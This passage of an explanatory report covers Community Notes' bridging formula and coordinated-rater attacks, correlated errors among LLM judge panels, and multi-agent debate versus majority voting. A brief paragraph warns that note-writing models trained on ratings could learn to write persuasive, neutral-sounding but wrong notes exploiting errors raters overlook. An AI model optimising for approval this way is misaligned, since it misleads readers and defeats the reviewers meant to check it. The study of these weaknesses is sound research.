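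### Coordinated raters

Bridging makes it harder for one political group to get its own notes approved, but a coordinated group might imitate agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, tested this in a simulation using real ratings. They looked at notes that had at least ten ratings and below-median helpfulness. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7 per cent of these notes over the threshold.

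The figure applies to the basic formula alone. They didn't manipulate any notes on the live platform, which has several other defences:

- X looks for groups of accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to gather more ratings.
- A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
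- X compares the overall score with one based only on raters whom it asked to rate notes. If the two differ too much, it doesn't show the note.

X introduced the last of these because of this research. People can choose to rate a particular note, but they can't easily get X to ask them to rate it. Ordinary users may also rate a manipulated note down once it becomes visible. The 10.7 per cent figure is therefore a good reason not to rely on the formula alone, but it doesn't measure how often manipulation succeeds on X.

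Coordinated raters could also try to hide good notes. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Blocking a note is probably easier than promoting one, because a system that requires both sides to agree lets either side prevent publication. Stricter requirements would make false approval harder but would also delay good notes.

### Whether approval means accuracy

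The formula discounts approval that can be explained by the raters' viewpoint. If the left believes a false claim and the right doesn't, a note repeating the claim will get a low helpfulness value. But if both sides believe it, or neither has reason to doubt it, the note can score well. For example, left-wing and right-wing raters are equally likely to accept the wrong opening year for a bridge. Bridging protects against partisan errors much better than against plausible ones, which Wikipedia's patrollers also tended to miss.

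Requiring approval from both sides can also block accurate notes. Suppose nationalists and their opponents had rated two notes about Jasenovac, one accurate and one minimising the crimes. If each side approved only the note it agreed with, neither would appear. This would be better than publishing the false one, but Wikipedia's sourcing rules let editors settle on the historians' account even if a large group objects. Cross-group approval provides no way to decide that one side is wrong.

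The best direct evidence of accuracy comes from a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, in which Miller and colleagues found 97 per cent of the notes they examined entirely accurate. But vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources, and Community Notes might do worse on breaking news. The study also doesn't show that the rating system was responsible. If the notes X rejected were just as accurate, the accuracy was due to the writers rather than the ratings.

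Some evidence suggests that many rejected notes are accurate. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for 74 per cent of misleading posts with accurate notes, X never showed those notes. Readers can perhaps put some trust in a note they see, but a post without a note may still be false, and a note X hasn't shown may be accurate.

The AI notes give another clue about what raters reward. In Li and Bakker's study, raters could attach reasons to their ratings. These are the reasons they gave for rating a note "not helpful" or only "somewhat helpful", averaged over posts that had both kinds of note.

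| Complaint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Raters who criticized a note called it incorrect about as often whether an AI or a human had written it. They complained less often about bias and poor sources in AI notes, and more often that the note was unnecessary, for instance because the AI had taken a joke literally. A smaller share of the ratings on AI notes were critical, so every complaint except that the note was unnecessary may have been rarer overall. But the AI notes' advantage seems to come more from tone and sourcing than from accuracy. Good sources make a note easier to check, while a neutral tone doesn't, and false notes can have one too.

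When Wojcik and colleagues surveyed people in April 2022, those who saw a note that the formula had rated highly were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than those who saw no note, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. This shows that the notes persuade people in both parties. But a convincing false note might do the same, and the researchers didn't have anyone independently check the notes, so the surveys don't establish that the notes were accurate either.

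The gap between approval and accuracy may matter more as AI writers improve. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that models trained to win high ratings could learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, though they had not observed this. Since then, the Community Writer's developers have trained its models on past ratings and built it to maximise the number of notes X shows. This training will also improve accuracy if raters reliably notice errors, but otherwise it may teach the models which errors people overlook.

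The same limitation would apply to a panel of AI reviewers. A developer could use the formula to discount approval that comes mainly from models with similar rating habits, such as those from one company. This would reduce favouritism between related models, but it wouldn't remove a mistake that all the models share. How often that happens depends on how independent their errors are.

As with edit survival, only an outside check of both accepted and rejected work could show whether approval tracks accuracy. Experts could do this for notes. Suppose 95 out of 100 published notes were accurate. If 90 out of 100 unpublished notes were accurate too, most notes would be accurate as written, and the raters would be adding little. If only 50 were, cross-group approval would be a useful sign of accuracy. The experts should also check notes on subjects that don't divide left from right, where raters'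 usual disagreements give the formula the least information.

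## How much independent evidence a group of reviewers gives

Agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. The mathematics of independent voters dates from the eighteenth century, and researchers have recently measured how far panels of AI models are from being independent.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how likely a majority vote is to be right. His jury theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, that each voter is more likely than not to find it, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

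Suppose nine voters face a two-way choice and each is right 68 per cent of the time. The majority is right if at least five of them are. The chance that exactly *j* are right is

C(9, *j*) × 0.68^*j* × 0.32^(9−*j*),

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* voters out of nine. For five, six, seven, eight and nine correct voters, this gives 19.2, 27.2, 24.8, 13.2 and 3.1 per cent, which add up to 87.5 per cent.

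| Independent voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 68% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 87.5% | 26.7% |

If voters are usually wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. But if each voter is right 68 per cent of the time, a unanimous verdict from nine of them is almost conclusive, because all nine would be wrong only about once in 28,000 votes.

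### Crowd review against journal referees

Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, use this result to argue that an open crowd would pick out good academic papers more reliably than a journal's one to three referees. Researchers would post papers on a public site, where anyone could review them. This needn't take more work in total, because every review would remain available, whereas reviews from a journal that rejects a paper are normally ignored by the next one. Even going from three reviewers to five would help, as the table shows.

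Reviewers usually give more than a yes or no, so Arvan and colleagues prove two theorems about scores. In the first, each reviewer's score equals the paper's quality plus a random error with variance σ². The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of σ²/*n*, and larger groups are less likely to rank two papers in the wrong order. The second theorem allows reviewers to disagree about what makes a paper good. If their standards deviate from the shared one in random directions, the deviations tend to cancel out.

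One objection is that journals may choose better reviewers than a crowd would supply. Arvan and colleagues accept that this would defeat their argument, unless readers knew each reviewer's competence and could weight the scores accordingly. But they doubt that journals choose so well. In a 1982 study, researchers resubmitted twelve psychology articles to the journals that had already published them. Nine went unrecognised, and the journals rejected eight of those, often for "serious methodological flaws". The study gives a reason to doubt referees, but it doesn't show that a crowd would have done better.

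The more serious objection is that reviews on a public site may not be independent, because reviewers can read each other's reviews and follow an influential one. Arvan and colleagues reply that influence does little harm as long as reviewers add some insight of their own. They cite experiments in which academics predicted whether published findings would replicate. Prediction markets, where participants could see what others thought, did at least as well as private surveys.

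This reply doesn't help if reviewers share a bias before they read anyone else's review. *Crowd-sourced peer review* (Muller, 2025) gives a counterexample in which established researchers favour work consistent with their own, and the probability that the crowd publishes a revolutionary idea tends to zero as the crowd grows. Reviewers of such a paper resemble the 40 per cent voters in the table, even if they judge ordinary papers well. Arvan and colleagues expect a wider crowd to contain fewer people with a stake in the established view. That may be true, but adding reviewers helps only if the new ones don't share the bias.

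### How shared mistakes reduce the number of votes

Voters can make the same mistakes without communicating. Suppose two-thirds of the questions are straightforward, and each of nine voters gets 90 per cent of these right. The remaining third contain a trap, such as a false date that many books repeat, and each voter gets only 24 per cent of these right, which makes each voter right 68 per cent of the time overall. The majority gets 99.9 per cent of the straightforward questions right but only 4.2 per cent of those with a trap, so it is also right 68 per cent of the time, no better than a single voter.

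The same thing can happen to readers of a Wikipedia article. In the first section's example, ten readers who each had a one-in-five chance of fixing an error left 11 per cent of errors unfixed. If a fifth of the errors look right to everybody, and each reader has a one-in-four chance of fixing any other error, the average chance is still one in five. But ten readers now leave about 25 per cent of the errors unfixed, and adding more readers can't get this below 20 per cent.

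To measure the overlap, researchers record a 1 whenever a judge is wrong and a 0 whenever it is right, then calculate the correlation between two judges' records. A correlation of 0 means the judges are both wrong on the same item only as often as expected by chance. If two judges are each wrong on 32 of 100 items, they would both be wrong on about 10 by chance. With a correlation of 0.391, they would both be wrong on about 19.

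The average correlation determines a panel's effective number of votes, the number of fully independent reviewers that would carry the same information:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation),

where *k* is the number of judges. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging *n* independent errors, each with variance σ², leaves a variance of σ²/*n*. For *k* errors with an average correlation of *r*, the variance is σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

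Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation brings this number closer to 1 / 0.391, so a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

| Judges | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
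| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

The effective number of votes doesn't directly predict how accurate a panel will be. In the trap example, the voters' errors correlate at 0.44, which gives about two effective votes, yet the majority is no more accurate than one voter. Other panels with the same effective number may do better.

### Nine AI judges with about two votes

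The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Every item had 100 human annotations, and the most common one served as the ground truth.

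Kohli simulated nine judges to predict how well independent judges would do. The simulated judges had the same error patterns as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items, but Kohli drew each judge's errors separately. The study also included RewardBench, a set of tasks in which the judge picks the better of two AI responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
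|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The prediction for MNLI is higher than the 87.5 per cent in the earlier example partly because MNLI has three possible answers, so mistaken votes can split between the two wrong ones.

The best single judge beat the panel on three datasets and nearly tied with it on MNLI. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, because someone without an answer key wouldn't know which judge to choose. The average judge scored about 67.5 per cent on MNLI, so the panel was a better choice than a random judge.

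All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Ordinary difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human annotators, explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap between 72 and 94 per cent. Rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI by only 0.2 points.

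Some of these errors are debatable. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35 per cent of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity probably isn't the main reason the judges' errors are correlated, since the correlation was even higher, at 0.44, on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

### When every judge agrees

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items, and 90.9 per cent of those verdicts were right. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1 per cent of the time. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign that a verdict is right, but if the judges had erred independently, about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong instead of 9.1 per cent.

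Unanimous verdicts did much better in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026). Amazon researchers had LLM judges check whether a product's description supported a claim about it, such as its colour. They used seven model families with three prompts each, which made 21 judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so their votes gave about as much evidence as 2.6 independent ones. Even so, the panel was more accurate than any single judge. An expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none.

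This task was easier in one important way, because the judges had the relevant text in front of them. The expert's sample also included only cases in which the panel agreed with the data creators' original label, so the verdicts had already passed another check. The comparison between the panel and its members is also partly circular, because the panel helped determine the labels used to score it. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without human review whenever the panel's majority matched the original.

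Without an answer key, no amount of agreement can prove that judges are right, because they may all be wrong. But if two judges disagree about which answers are correct, at least one must have made a mistake, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to detect some of the mistakes that models share. Models are asked separately about two opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, because one of the statements must be false. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check misses their shared mistake because neither has contradicted itself. Suppose two models accept the same false statement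 in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they both also accept the true one. The check detects six shared errors and misses four. It would detect even fewer if one of the models had been trained to avoid contradicting itself.

### Whether people are more independent

Kohli also estimated how many effective votes a panel of ten people would have. For each item, Kohli simulated a panel by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 annotations and treating them as the votes of ten people. The estimates were 5.8 effective votes for MNLI, 4.8 for SNLI and 4.0 for AlphaNLI, about twice the figures for the AI judges. By the formula, a simulated panel of nine would have between 3.9 and 5.5, which makes the gap slightly smaller.

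A bigger problem is that the ground truth was the majority view of the same annotators. If most annotators misread a sentence, their shared mistake counted as the correct answer, and an AI judge that read it properly was marked wrong. The comparison therefore favours people. It shows that people stray from the majority human view in more varied ways than the models do, but it doesn't show that people's errors are more independent.

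Forecasting offers a fairer test because events show which answers were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites earlier research in which correlations between human forecasters were typically 0.1 to 0.3. The human forecasters answered different questions, and a surprising event will make any group of forecasters wrong in the same direction, but both problems would have to be large to explain the difference.

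### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Kohli's panel had only nine members. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers on two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

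Some overlap is inevitable, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. On Helm, being from the same company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on wrong answers, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added between 5 and 6.

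Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this pattern, since two models that both find the true answer would appear to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. The models tended to err on the same items and in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' shared error by only about 5 per cent.

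More recent models don't seem to have become more independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a model that differs from an ordinary LLM by returning probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They then gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 84 items on which Jev had made some of its most confident errors. Of the 252 verdicts, 96 per cent repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, about 50 per cent would have done so, given how often each judge made that mistake elsewhere. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's error 95 per cent of the time.

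Human raters had disagreed with each other on many of these items, so some of Jev's answers may have been defensible. Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the judges' verdicts, but the combination was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge in any test.

In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), excess agreement rose from 0.056 between two models from 2024 to 0.178 between two from 2026. Further measurement showed that agreement with human readers had risen at a similar rate, which corrected an earlier version's conclusion that better models agree more with each other but not with people. The best model agreed with readers about as much as another reader did (0.047 and 0.040), but pairs of recent models agreed with each other far more. The study measured agreement, not errors, so part of the increase may reflect better reading.

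### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, so a false date that is common on the web can end up in every model's training data. The models also have similar designs. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, after controlling for the models' developers and accuracy.

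Companies also train models on the output of other models. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, which is a modified Qwen model. Its published training code uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the training examples. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the judges in the study, is from the same family as Sol, so the Decider could have learned some of Luna's habits even though a different company released it.

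Connections between models are often hidden. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the Helm benchmark questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public information linking the two.

Models may also have picked up similar habits of judgement. On the MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half the mistakes were seeing a contradiction where most people saw none. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges generally gave lower marks than human raters, perhaps because they applied the criteria too literally or tended to avoid top marks. The study couldn't separate these explanations from the effects of shared training, and most companies don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to do so.

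### Adding reviewers that err differently

One remedy is to use models from different companies, which Scarinci and colleagues found had a modest benefit. Three judges from three model families were right 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 89.9 per cent for one family with three prompts. Kohli found that judges' errors were only slightly more correlated within the same company (about 0.44) than across companies (0.39). The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

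Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain why variety can disappoint. If two judges accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

If two judges each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate judge from another model family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this share to 8.2 per cent. But if the new judge accepts 30 per cent of false claims, the share rises to 10.8 per cent, despite the lower correlation.

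In one test, Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the models' activity, that share rose slightly.

Giving the panel a different kind of evidence may help more. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven LLM judges decide whether programs were correct. One task was to count the whole numbers with *n* digits that start or end with 1. A program used the correct formula, 18 × 10^(*n*−2) for *n* greater than 1, but the panel voted 4–3 against it. One judge offered a mistaken derivation. Running a fifth of the available tests showed that the program gave the right results.

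When Shu used such a test result to replace one majority vote in every 4–3 decision, the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4 to 85.6 per cent. Testing the 5–2 decisions would have made no difference, because replacing one vote can't change their outcome. In a related experiment, where the test result replaced a randomly chosen judge, accuracy also improved but the effective number of votes barely changed, which is another reason not to rely on that number alone.

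The tests alone were right 87.6 per cent of the time, so anyone who had them would have done better to ignore the panel. However, the tests had an advantage, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the full set of tests, which included these. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to factual claims, which cannot be checked by running a program. If a panel accepts a claim in circumstances where its judges tend to miss the same errors, the system checks the claim against sources.

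People can also catch errors that models share. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared how five LLMs and a large group of physicians diagnosed 2,133 written medical cases. Four of the models were more accurate than the average physician. But when a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Groups that combined physicians and models did better than groups of either alone.

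Zöller and colleagues used GPT-4-generation models, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Physicians may now have fewer errors to correct, and the remaining errors may be on cases that physicians also find difficult. Before adding people to a panel, a developer should therefore measure how often those people are right on the items that current models get wrong.

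## AI models that criticise and revise each other's answers

Most of the AI judges described so far voted without reading each other's verdicts. Editors on a Wikipedia talk page read each other's arguments and sometimes change their minds. Language models can also revise their answers after reading each other's arguments, so one model that detects a mistake might lead four that missed it to correct their verdicts, but the four might also lead it to drop a valid objection.

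### How a debate works

In multi-agent debate, several agents work on the same question. An agent here is a running copy of a language model, and all the copies often come from the same model. The usual procedure is:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent receives the others' answers, along with their reasoning.
3. Each agent answers again, and may keep or change its answer.
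4. After one or more rounds of exchange and revision, the most common answer becomes the final one.

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this procedure in 2023 to improve models' factual accuracy and reasoning. Later researchers varied which agents read which answers, or gave the agents different roles.

Suppose three agents multiply 17 by 24. If two get 408 and one gets 398, a simple vote already gives the right answer. If two get 398 and one gets 408, the vote fails. A debate then succeeds only if at least one of the two agents that got 398 checks the working and switches to 408, while the agent that got 408 keeps its answer.

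In a review pipeline, one model writes an answer, another looks for faults in it, and the first then revises it. There is no vote, so the result depends on what the reviewer objects to and how the writer responds.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

A debate starts with several separate answers, so it might beat a single model only because it has more answers to vote on. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) checked this by also taking a vote on the agents' first answers, before any discussion. The study used five copies of a small model and seven tests, which covered arithmetic, school maths problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing how a passage continues, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two AI responses.

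| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did best with both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But Qwen's average depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99 per cent and two rounds of debate scored 76. On the other six tests, Qwen averaged 73.4 per cent with debate and 73.2 with the vote. With Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. This kind of debate seems rarely to improve on a vote, but these results don't show that it is usually much worse.

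Choi and colleagues found similar results with larger models. When three GPT-4 agents debated for one round, they scored within about one point of a vote on four tests. Debate did better on the medical test when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and programmer, scoring 84.2 per cent compared with 82.4 for a vote.

Some of the earlier evidence for debate may have come from how researchers graded the answers. When Choi and colleagues used an older method to extract final answers from the agents' text, debate scored 75.3 per cent on the school maths problems and voting scored 67.0. When they told the agents to give their answers in a standard format, voting scored 94.0 per cent and debate 88.7.

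### Why the expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and is also the probability that it will give that answer. After each round, the agent updates its weights by counting the answers it has read, including its own:

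new weight of an answer = old weight + number of agents that gave it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 60 per cent. If four of the five happen to give the right answer, its weight becomes 3 + 4 = 7 out of a new total of 10, and each agent's belief in it rises to 70 per cent. If only two do, that belief falls to 50 per cent. The table shows every possible result.

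| Agents giving the right answer | Chance of this happening | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |

The beliefs in the last column, weighted by their chances, average exactly 60 per cent. On average, three of the five new answers are right, the same proportion as in the old weights, so adding them doesn't change the expected belief. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

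In this example, the debate still makes the vote less accurate. A vote on the first answers would be right 68.3 per cent of the time, but a vote after one round of debate would be right only 66.7 per cent of the time. The votes are no longer independent, because all five agents have read the same answers, and an unlucky first round makes each of them less likely to be right.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

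- The agents start with the same beliefs.
- Every agent reads every other agent's answer. More generally, the result holds if an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included.
- Agents count answers and ignore how good the arguments are or how confident the other agents sound.
- Agents learn nothing new between rounds except each other's answers.

In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly steady from round to round on most tests, but Qwen's agents fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent on formal logic over five rounds. On arithmetic, they averaged only 54.0 per cent in the first recorded round of debate, compared with 81.4 per cent for a single agent working alone. The first exchange apparently lowered their accuracy, which the theorem doesn't predict.

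Choi and colleagues then changed the procedure so that an agent kept its answer once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average score reached 82.9 per cent, well above the vote. This procedure needs an answer key, so they also tried using the majority's answer instead. Two versions of this scored about 76.3 per cent after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below a plain vote.

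### When debate helps

Debate sometimes improves accuracy even without such changes. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) repeated Du and colleagues' procedure on newer models, with three agents and five rounds. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 36.7 to 45.2 per cent between the first and last rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 68.6 to 74.1 per cent. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for five other combinations of model and test, and a very small Llama model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 42 to 33 per cent.

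When an agent changed its answer, the new one was wrong in 53 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the test and whether the agent was debating or reviewing its own work. However, fewer than 2 per cent of the changes replaced a right answer. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy, so even a modest number of real corrections can raise it. In the AIME debates, 84 per cent of GPT-4.1's changes led to a wrong answer, yet its accuracy rose.

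Hu and colleagues, by contrast, proved in 2025 that debate can beat a vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can be consistent with Choi and colleagues' result. The two theorems differ mainly in whether they assume that right answers are more persuasive. Hu and colleagues assume that at least one agent's first response fits the truth better than any false alternative, and that the other agents take it as evidence of the truth, so a right answer attracts more support than a wrong one. In Choi and colleagues' model, right and wrong answers have the same influence.

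In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small models. They showed an agent the reasoning of other agents after removing every mention of the final answer. Correct reasoning made the agent favour the right answer more than equally long wrong reasoning did, for both models and on both tests they used. The agents were therefore responding to the arguments, which the martingale theorem leaves out, as well as counting answers.

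Agents can be persuaded of the right answer only if one of them argues for it, so Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to make right answers more common among the starting answers. They drew ten answers from a model and began the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions for which at least one of the five was right rose from 79.2 to 91.0 per cent. The theorem takes the starting answers as given, so it doesn't cover this improvement.

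Choosing varied answers also brings in more unusual wrong answers, and it doesn't help the agents tell right answers from wrong ones. These debates beat a vote on most tests, but on the full set of MMLU questions, a broad test of academic subjects, they scored 74.3 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent for the vote.

Zhu and colleagues also had agents state their confidence from 0 to 10, so that a confident answer could count for more than a hesitant one. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the three agents with the right answer give a confidence of 8, the two with the wrong answer give 4, and each answer adds a tenth of its confidence score instead of 1. The right answer's weight becomes 3 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 and the wrong one's becomes 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.8, so belief in the right answer rises from 60 to 66 per cent. If all five agents were equally confident, belief would stay at 60 per cent.

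Zhu and colleagues proved that belief in the right answer rises on average if more confident answers are more likely to be right. Language models are often confident when wrong, so the researchers trained theirs by rewarding high confidence in right answers and penalising it in wrong ones. This method, combined with varied starting answers, beat a vote on every test with both models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points.

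However, the votes came from the untrained models, so some of the gain may have come from training rather than debate. On GPQA, Qwen scored 33.5 per cent with a vote and 36.1 per cent with the full method. A version trained without the confidence reward scored 35.3 per cent, so stated confidence accounts for little of that gain.

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare voting and debate more fairly by using the same trained model for both. For debate training, they gave the model two of its own attempts at a maths problem, usually with conflicting answers, and rewarded it if it then reached the right answer. After ordinary maths training, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2 per cent across four tests with voting and 53.6 per cent with debate. After debate training, it averaged 56.7 per cent with voting and 61.6 per cent with debate.

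Liu and colleagues explain this by adding a term to the update rule for the agent's own assessment of the arguments:

new weight of an answer = old weight + weight from the agent's own critique + weight from the answers it has read.

Suppose the agent starts with a weight of 3 out of 5 on the right answer, a belief of 60 per cent. Its critique adds one unit of weight, with 0.9 on the right answer and 0.1 on the wrong one. If three of the five agents give the right answer, their answers add another 3 out of 5. The right answer then has 3 + 0.9 + 3 = 6.9 out of 11, and the agent's belief in it rises to 62.7 per cent. If the critique had split its unit 60–40, the belief would have stayed at 60 per cent. In this account, debate training helps by making the critique favour the right answer more strongly than the agent's current belief does.

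The improvement shrinks with each round because an equally good critique has less effect as the total weight grows. The agents also become more alike as they read the same answers, which leaves fewer independent votes. In three of the four tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

Both training methods need questions with known answers. The methods may teach a skill that also works on questions without known answers, such as open-ended writing, but both studies tested models only on questions with definite answers.

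The last way to improve a debate is to check the candidate answers instead of taking the most common one. Zhao and colleagues divide the results into three parts. Suppose a vote on the first answers gets 70 of 100 questions right. For another 12, at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and for the remaining 18 no agent does. If the debate and final check recover five of the 12, find the answer to one of the 18 and get three of the 70 wrong, the net gain is three questions. The martingale theorem is about the agents' average belief, so it doesn't cover a final step that can pick out a right answer held by a minority.

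Zhao and colleagues' final step combined a vote with a judgement by a model. Using this step on the first answers raised average accuracy from 76.1 to 76.5 per cent. Using it after three rounds of debate gave 78.5 per cent, so the debate itself added about two points. With one model, OLMo, however, debate lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems, even though agents had outvoted the right answer on 3 to 6 per cent of them. Zhao and colleagues say their results don't show that debate is generally better than voting.

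*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program trained on records of debates between AI agents to decide when to overrule the majority. About 81 per cent of its reversals were right, and it improved accuracy on all six sets of questions. This suggests that how agents argue gives some evidence of who is right, beyond how many agents take each side.

### When one model writes and another reviews

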